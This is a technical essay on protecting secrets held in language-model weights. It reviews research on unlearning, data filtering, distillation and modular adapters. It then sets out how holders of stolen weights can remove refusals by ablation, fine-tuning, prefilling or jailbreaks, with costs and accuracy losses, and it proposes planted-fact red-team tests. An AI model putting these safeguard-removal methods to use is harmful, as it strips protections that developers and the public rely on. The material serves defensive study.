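Fine-tuning, ablation and prefilling all change what a model does with the facts in its weights. If a fact isn't in the weights, these methods can get at most a guess from the model. A laboratory that fears theft might do better to remove its recipes from the model than to train the model not to mention them. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

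It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost a fact and a model that hides it may give the same answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal by the weights and not by the answers. Suppose the team had dropped news articles instead of forum text. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. In symbols,

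$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. There is no practical way to compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it.

### Retraining on some of the facts

The tester collects facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applies unlearning to all of them. The tester then retrains the model on most of them and asks it about the rest. The retraining contained nothing about the remaining facts, so if the model gets them right, they must have stayed in its weights after the unlearning.

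Deeb and Roger ran this test on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. Three of their sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark that uses fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for knowledge about dangerous weapons. They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text, and another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted material. They kept only versions of the model whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%.

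After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing accounts for part of this, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 65%, guessing alone would count as a recovery of 38%. The 88% figure is far above that, so most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger used RMU to unlearn the event years, they increased its strength until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the years.

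The results differed for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to remove that knowledge. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, close to the 31.2% accuracy that a model that had never seen the birthdays reached after the same retraining. Those two methods had therefore removed nearly everything the test could detect, but the third, RMU, had not. A laboratory that adds its recipes in a short final round of fine-tuning might therefore be able to remove them, but it would gain little, because it could go back to the version it saved before that round.

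Failing to recover facts by retraining doesn't prove they were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tested a case like this by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35% to 83% after retraining, so the test can detect even fairly selective hiding.

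### Other ways back to the facts

Someone who has the weights can also use the methods that remove refusals. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried five of these methods on versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. The versions had been treated with RMU, with a second unlearning method called NPO, or with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the untreated model scored 64.4% and guessing would score 25%.

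| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from a middle layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the removed material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| An optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

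RMU hid the answers best from anyone reading the middle layers, but it was the easiest of the three to undo by every other means. NPO was harder to undo, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ten examples from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO, even though the examples contained none of the tested knowledge. A thief could do the same with public text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) offers one explanation for NPO, which is that unlearning leaves the model at a sharp low point of the loss, so a small change to the weights is enough to move it out.

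The table probably overstates what a thief would recover. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which a thief might not have, although they also developed a version that doesn't need the original. To answer a WMDP question correctly, a model only has to give the correct letter a higher probability than three others, but a thief trying to recover the dropped data wouldn't have four options to choose from.

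### What newer unlearning methods have changed

Recent methods resist relearning better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) again uses Zephyr-7B and measures how much accuracy on WMDP biology recovers after fine-tuning on samples of the removed material. With standard NPO, accuracy was 26% after unlearning and 51% after three passes of fine-tuning. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 60 samples raised accuracy to 63%, about what the untreated model scored in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. With a hardened version of NPO, the same 60 samples raised it only to 36%.

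That is a real improvement, but an attack with 60 samples is small. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes another hardened method, still describes existing methods as lacking robustness and says the reason they fail remains poorly understood.

Better tests have meanwhile found more knowledge left behind. An ideal unlearned model would behave like one that had never seen the facts, so researchers often compare unlearned models with models that never saw them. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) shows that this comparison can mislead when it uses the same wording as the unlearning data. Of the candidate models produced by methods that train on a loss, 77% to 87% still showed signs of the facts when the questions were reworded. Methods that edit the weights directly made models forget the facts across different wordings but damaged other knowledge.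 Only 3 of 820 candidates met all three of the study's criteria, though the study attributes this more to its fixed thresholds than to the methods.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) finds that for five unlearning methods, questions that need several steps of reasoning usually recover more of the removed knowledge than direct questions do. A training plan could likewise reveal a recipe that the model no longer states outright.

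A low recovery rate can also mean that unlearning broke the model. In the relearning tests in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered almost nothing because they could no longer answer most questions of any kind. A laboratory that looked only at the recovery rate would have counted them as successes.

### Never teaching the model the facts

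Filtering avoids the problem by removing the facts from the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A looser filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier to be rechecked. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

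The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it, well past the several hundred steps at which defences added after pretraining usually fail. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can do that can also train for longer. They expect the training data to be harder to get than the computing time, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Data about trade secrets is much harder to get, since the laboratory's experiment notes are not for sale.

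A filter can also remove single words or phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In their strongest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 as much.

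Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring a model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. That advantage looks much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, which put document filtering more than ten times ahead of safeguards added later. But the two studies compared filtering with different safeguards and tested different abilities. Rathi and Radford tested how well the model predicted medical papers in general, while O'Brien and colleagues tested its answers to particular questions. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but in both studies the attacker had to teach the model the subject again from text that contained it.

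Token filtering might suit the laboratory, which could train the model on an experiment note with the clause about forum text blanked out. It would be harder to find everything else from which the model could infer that the laboratory left out forum text, such as a data-loading script that lists no forum source.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

By the time a laboratory decides to remove some knowledge, it may already have trained an expensive model on it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make unlearning last without filtering all the original data. They first suppressed the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they used distillation, training a new model (the student) from random weights to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities. Those outputs don't express the hidden knowledge,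 so the student is never trained on it.

The random starting weights were essential. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it still relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore produce nearly identical outputs even though one retains a great deal of knowledge that the other lacks.

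Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. At the strongest settings this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing, and it needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

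Those models had just 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the knowledge to remove, the method still slowed relearning. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired this model too briefly, using 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a laboratory's largest model.

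The laboratory could use distillation to make a version of its assistant for contractors. It would have to check the suppressed model's behavior as well as its statements, since a student model could learn a recipe from a few thousand training plans that all leave out forum text.

### Keeping the recipes somewhere else

Removing the recipes would take away knowledge that the laboratory's researchers built the model to use. Non-disclosure training keeps that knowledge available to them. The alternatives worth comparing with it are methods that store the recipes outside the main weights, where staff can still use them, or that limit how many recipes one theft exposes.

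| Where the recipes are | What the stolen weights contain | What else would expose the recipes |
|---|---|---|
| A document store that the model reads when needed | No recipes, if nobody ever trained the model on them | Theft of the documents, or of conversations that quote them |
| Adapters or modules stored apart from the main model | Few or no recipes, if the main model never trained on them | Theft of the adapter, or of a running copy with the adapter attached |
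| A separate model for each project | All of one project's recipes | Theft of another project's model |

The evidence for the document store comes from a result that O'Brien and colleagues reported as a weakness of filtering. They wrote 1,000 biology questions from paper abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, although they had never learned the subject. This ability is a problem for a developer who publishes weights, but the laboratory needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. With a document store, the laboratory can also give each researcher different permissions, which it cannot do with weights.

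However, their questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract. Planning a training run may draw on hundreds of notes, many of which nobody would think to search for. A model trained on all the notes can connect them without a search, and none of these experiments shows how much of that ability the laboratory would lose by using a document store instead. The laboratory would also have to keep staff conversations out of later training data, or the recipes would end up in the weights.

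Adapters may suit skills too large for a prompt, such as fluency in an internal codebase. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects, including the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. In one arrangement, they trained the main model without the special subjects and then added a low-rank adapter for each. In another, called GRAM, they built small removable modules into the model and trained each mainly on its own subject.

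With the adapter or module for a subject detached, both arrangements performed close to a model that had never seen the subject, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of it. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning. With the adapter or module attached, the models did about as well as one trained on everything. Results were similar for larger versions, up to 5 billion weights. But adapters worked badly in combination, which matters to a researcher who needs several projects at once. GRAM's modules did not have this problem. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may do worse with more data and longer training than the experiments used, and that nobody knows whether later chat training would preserve the separation.

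Separation depends on sorting the documents correctly. When only half the training data had labels, the main model learned much of the special subjects from the unlabelled half. Roland and colleagues measured its knowledge as the share of ordinary training that would reach the same level. This share was 0.85 for subjects whose adapter they had detached and 0.60 for GRAM. It is never close to zero, because general text teaches some of any subject. A laboratory's recipes turn up in chat messages, code comments and meeting notes, so poor labelling is likely.

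The laboratory also has to separate the recipes before the main model learns them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining by letting marked text change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later sets to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead tries to remove biology knowledge from a finished mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. After the researchers cut out the experts that were supposed to hold the knowledge, but before a further clean-up step, the rest of the model still scored 64.3% on WMDP.

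Small traces of private data can remain outside the removable part of a model, even when that part was trained separately. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model whose experts are trained on different private collections and which can run with any of those experts removed. According to *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, the part of FlexOlmo that chooses between experts reveals the average of the private documents' numerical representations. That average would probably reveal the documents' general subject but not a particular recipe.

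The adapter needs as much protection as the notes it learned from. Whoever steals it along with the main model has the complete model, and can question it with all the methods that work on an ordinary secret-keeping model. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some tests can detect whether a particular text was in an adapter's training data, so a thief with a leaked note might be able to confirm that it is genuine. An adapter is also a smaller file than a whole model, so it is quicker to copy. Keeping it separate helps only if the laboratory stores it on other machines, attaches it only for the people who need it, and never merges it into the main weights.

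Using a separate model for each project limits the damage from one theft but doesn't protect the project whose model the thief takes. It is also the most expensive option. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, training five models on differently filtered data took five times as much computing as training one. Starting all five from a shared base and fine-tuning a full copy for each subject reduced the training computing to that of one model, but the developer still had to store and run five. And a method that every project uses, such as leaving out forum text, would be in all five models, so a thief could get it by stealing any one of them.

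## What obstacles remain after the silence is removed?

The best case for non-disclosure training is that a thief who wants the secrets in a model's weights has to do more than undo that training. They also have to think of the right questions, tell true answers from false ones, avoid damaging the model while altering it, and find the people and computers to run it. A group that could do most of this might still fail at one step.

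However, only some of these obstacles come from the training. A thief would need the same machines to run a model that answered every question, and would still have to work out what to ask it. The training protects the secrets only by adding to this difficulty.

### Knowing what to ask

A thief who has never seen the experiment notes doesn't know that the third run matters, or that the team has a code name for its data filter, and so won't ask about either. This protects odd, isolated facts, but a rival mostly wants things that any AI researcher could list, such as which data went into the model, how the learning rate changed during training, and which ideas the team gave up. A researcher could write several hundred such questions in a few days, and putting them all to the model takes only computing time.

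A thief can even use refusals to find what a model is hiding, as Rager and colleagues' program used them to find forbidden topics. Denials reveal less. But in the only experiment where classifiers failed to detect concealment in large models, the concealment came from the prompt, which a thief controls.

So not knowing what to ask is a serious obstacle for an amateur and a small one for another AI laboratory.

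### Checking the answers

The strongest part of the case is that the thief would have difficulty checking the model's answers. How much of that difficulty remains depends on what the laboratory trained the model to do. If it trained the model only to refuse, the answers after removal are what the model would ordinarily give, including its usual errors. The largest censored models stated more than 80% of their suppressed facts when given a plain-text prompt. If the laboratory also trained the model to give false answers, the thief has much more reason to doubt what they read.

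A well-funded thief can test many of the model's answers in small training runs, for instance by comparing models trained with and without forum text. Such tests don't show what the laboratory did, but the thief probably cares more about whether leaving out the text helps.

Suppose the altered model makes 50 claims of this kind and each takes 100 GPU-hours to check. Checking them all would take 5,000 GPU-hours, or a little over three days on 64 GPUs. These numbers are invented, and some claims would need far larger runs, because a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. Even if a third of the claims are wrong, testing 50 specific ideas takes much less work than searching for them from scratch.

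The laboratory's failed ideas are harder to exploit in this way. A list of experiments that didn't work is valuable because it saves a rival from repeating them, but a thief who doubts the list has to run the experiments anyway.

### What removal does to the model's abilities

Getting past a refusal can make a model much worse at the task it had refused. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this on subjects with answers they could check. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school maths or biology questions, by instruction or by fine-tuning on about 9,000 to 10,000 examples. This setup resembles a confidentiality rule more closely than most safety training does, because the model refuses one ordinary subject that it knows well.

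They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak (ways of getting past a refusal). If the original model's accuracy was $B$ and the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered was $J$, the loss was

$$\frac{B - J}{B}.$$

The worst loss was 92%, on maths. The 70-billion-weight model originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving fewer than 8% of them.

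Accuracy fell most under attacks in which another language model keeps rewording the request until the first model complies. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, as did filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, although those examples seldom got past refusals on biology. The size of the loss had no clear relation to how often an attack worked, so counting the questions a model answered would not reveal it. The 405-billion-weight model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

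A thief has little need for the rewording attacks, because they can change the model itself. But the fine-tuning result somewhat overstates what a thief could do, because Nikolić and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to questions from the forbidden subject, and a thief has no correct answers about the recipes.

Ablation doesn't require answers, but it noticeably lowers reasoning models' performance. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four such models and retested each on competition maths, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. The edit did work as intended. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused 93.4% of 487 test requests before the edit and 3.5% after it.

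How much the edit disrupts a model can depend on which part of the text is used to compute the direction. When the researchers used the end of the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its responses to requests that all four models normally refuse. Some of these responses looped endlessly or became gibberish. When they used the model's reasoning instead, 4.1% were unfinished, compared with 2.4% before any edit. A thief can try both methods and keep the edited model that works better.

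Editing damages ordinary chat models less. Across the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, the average score on five tests of knowledge, maths, programming and instruction-following changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Some results outside that comparison were worse. The version of Gemma-4-31B that Young edited with a correction for its architecture lost 21.4 points on average, and 53 on one programming test.

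Young also found that a common quick check, which measures how far the edit shifts the first word of harmless answers, did not predict the loss of ability. A careful thief would have to run proper tests of the model's abilities, but many of those are public.

### Changes that ordinary tests miss

An edited model can keep its test scores and still give different advice. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated version of each to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each of the four models made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

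Given the same evidence, the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to argue against their own decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. All the models followed the required answer format, and none showed any skill at predicting the market.

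The study is a draft by an independent researcher and covers one task, in Polish, with edited models from a single publisher. Fafuła also had to discard a first run because the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions. Some apparent damage from an edit may therefore come from the software around the model.

If the optimism carried over to research, an edited copy of the laboratory's model might overrate the experiments it proposes. That would matter to a thief who wanted to use the model for research as well as extract the recipes from it.

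But a thief can keep two copies, asking the altered one about the recipes and using the original for programming and planning. The original should work as well for the thief as it did for the laboratory's staff, except on tasks that it refuses. Damage to the altered copy then matters only if it affects the recipes themselves. None of these studies measured whether a number from a single experiment note survives fine-tuning or ablation, so losing such details could still be an obstacle.

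The thief can reduce the risk of being misled by damage from an edit by altering several copies in different ways and comparing their answers. If a fine-tuned copy and an ablated copy give the same obscure number, the edits probably didn't create it. Both copies could still be repeating a false answer that the laboratory trained the original model to give.

### Skill and hardware

A very large model takes a lot of memory. If the laboratory's model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, and just holding it takes 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts this to 500 gigabytes, or seven GPUs, though rounding the weights may bring some of the silence back, as it did with R1 1776. Training all the weights in the usual way takes about eight times as much memory as the two-terabyte file, but training adapters instead avoids most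 of that.

An organised group that can rent machines could do this, but a hobbyist could not. Renting is somewhat risky for a thief because it means putting the stolen file on somebody else's computers.

Removing refusals takes little work by comparison, at least on the models researchers have tried. Yamaguchi and colleagues' default procedure took about 200 GPU-hours, including data preparation, or a little over eight days on one GPU. Young edited models with 4 to 32 billion weights, using a few hundred prompts and one GPU for each.

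A group needs hardware to use the stolen model for anything, whether or not the laboratory trained it to keep secrets. A group that can already run the model can supply the opening words of an answer without more machines. It needs more hardware to overcome the silence only if prompting fails and it has to train the model.

### Who the training stops

How well the training protects a secret therefore depends mostly on who is trying to extract it. The table compares four kinds of adversary. No experiment has compared them directly, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence about each method.

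| Adversary | What they can do | What the silence adds | What else slows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using a served model | Send text to the model | A substantial obstacle | Filters, logs, account bans, and loss of accuracy from reworded requests |
| Employee with chat access | Ask many questions that look like ordinary work | Prevents accidental and casual disclosure | Logs, and the risk of losing their job |
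| Criminal group with the weights | Prompt and alter copies on rented machines | Probably days of work, and some doubt about the answers | Running the model, and convincing a buyer that the answers are true |
| State with the weights and a cluster | Alter many copies, and test recipes in training runs | Very little | The time and computing needed for those tests |

The training is most useful against the outsider, who can't change the weights and may have only a few attempts before someone notices, so even an imperfect refusal helps. The outsider is also the adversary most likely to depend on rewording attacks. If those attacks reduced the accuracy of the laboratory's model as much as they reduced the maths accuracy of Nikolić and colleagues' models, an outsider who got past the refusal might still get a wrong answer.

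With employees, the training mainly prevents accidents, such as the model mentioning one team's recipe while helping another team with code. A determined employee is harder to stop, because the model has to use the recipes to help with legitimate work. The employee may also be able to check the model's answer by asking a colleague.

A criminal group that wants a ransom might not care about the recipes, because it only has to prove that it has the weights. If a group wants to sell the recipes, the buyer has to trust answers that neither side can easily check, and might pay less if the developer is known to train its models to give false ones. But a rival laboratory that bought the weights could test the answers itself.

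A state with a large cluster faces the weakest obstacles. It can pay researchers to write the questions and run the experiments, and it may be able to check the model's answers against other sources, such as stolen documents or a recruited employee. The silence could still delay it, which matters because methods lose value as rivals discover them independently. But a delay of a few days would rarely make much difference to a method that gives a laboratory an advantage for months.

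### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

A developer that publishes weights has to assume that all of these adversaries will have them. OpenAI made that assumption when it decided whether to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

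OpenAI imagined an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. OpenAI played the attacker itself, using its own training methods.

The researchers easily removed the refusals with extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers spent most of their effort making the model more capable, by training it to use a web browser for biology and giving it 264 hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

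The biology training helped, partly because the model no longer refused. In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3, one of the company's strongest closed models at the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and the original model had never refused those exercises. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

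OpenAI therefore based its decision on what the model could do without its refusals, which is also the right starting point for a laboratory worried about theft. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the danger, because their specialist training data was limited and their tools were simple.

OpenAI also drew some reassurance from the fact that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss added little. The same reassurance isn't available for trade secrets, because no public model contains the laboratory's recipes.

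Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not improve the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test, so asking repeatedly may not make up for missing knowledge. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on only about half of several biology datasets, yet it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut. A laboratory that reduced how often its recipes appeared in the training data, without removing them, might likewise find that the model had learned them anyway.

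### Testing a model with planted facts

A laboratory could measure how well its training protects secrets by planting invented facts. It would write, say, 100 facts in the style of its real recipes and put them in documents that resemble experiment notes, code comments and staff messages. Some facts should appear in hundreds of documents and others in only one or two, because real recipes vary in the same way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes training on synthetic documents as a common technique for giving a model invented beliefs.

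The facts should concern an imaginary project, or the laboratory should plant them in a separate copy of the model, so that its own researchers don't act on them. They should also be independent, so that recovering one doesn't help a tester guess another. The laboratory should plant them at the same stage of training as the real recipes, since Deeb and Roger found that facts a model learned late were easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

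The laboratory then trains the model not to reveal the planted facts, using its usual method. It should also check that the model can still use those facts in its work, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their secrets. Otherwise, a low recovery rate might only mean that the training had damaged the model's knowledge of the facts.

Next, testers who don't know the answers receive the weights, a realistic budget and permission to use any method. One team could also get the list of questions, while another learns only that the model comes from an AI laboratory. The difference between their scores would show how much protection comes from not knowing what to ask.

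Here is an invented set of results:

| Model | Facts recovered out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Saw the facts, no silence training | 80 |
| Saw the facts, trained to keep silent | 6 |
| Same silent model, after the testers removed the silence | 70 |
| Never saw the facts | 4 |

The first row shows what there is to protect. The model without silence training failed to state 20 of the facts, probably because it never learned them well, and the silence deserves no credit for those. The last row shows how many facts a tester can get by guessing. That leaves 80 − 4 = 76 facts that the silence could have withheld. If testers recover $x$ facts, the share withheld is

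$$\frac{80 - x}{80 - 4}.$$

The silent model's protection rate is 74/76, or about 97%, which fairly describes how well it is protected against someone who only asks questions. Once the silence is removed, as someone who has the weights can do, the rate falls to 10/76, or about 13%.

The estimate of the share withheld is uncertain because the test used only 100 facts. If the testers recovered 70 of them, their true success rate on facts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Even if the other counts were exact, the share withheld would then lie between about 1% and 25%.

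The laboratory should also count wrong answers. Testers who get 70 of 100 answers right have learned less than testers who get 70 of 75 right. Each tester could rank their answers by confidence before seeing the results, which would show whether a thief could tell which answers were reliable.

A low recovery rate would still be weaker evidence than a high one, because better testers might recover more. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that researchers have measured existing elicitation techniques on models not built to resist them. So if the laboratory has hardened its model, the testers need time to design attacks for it, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test as new methods appear.
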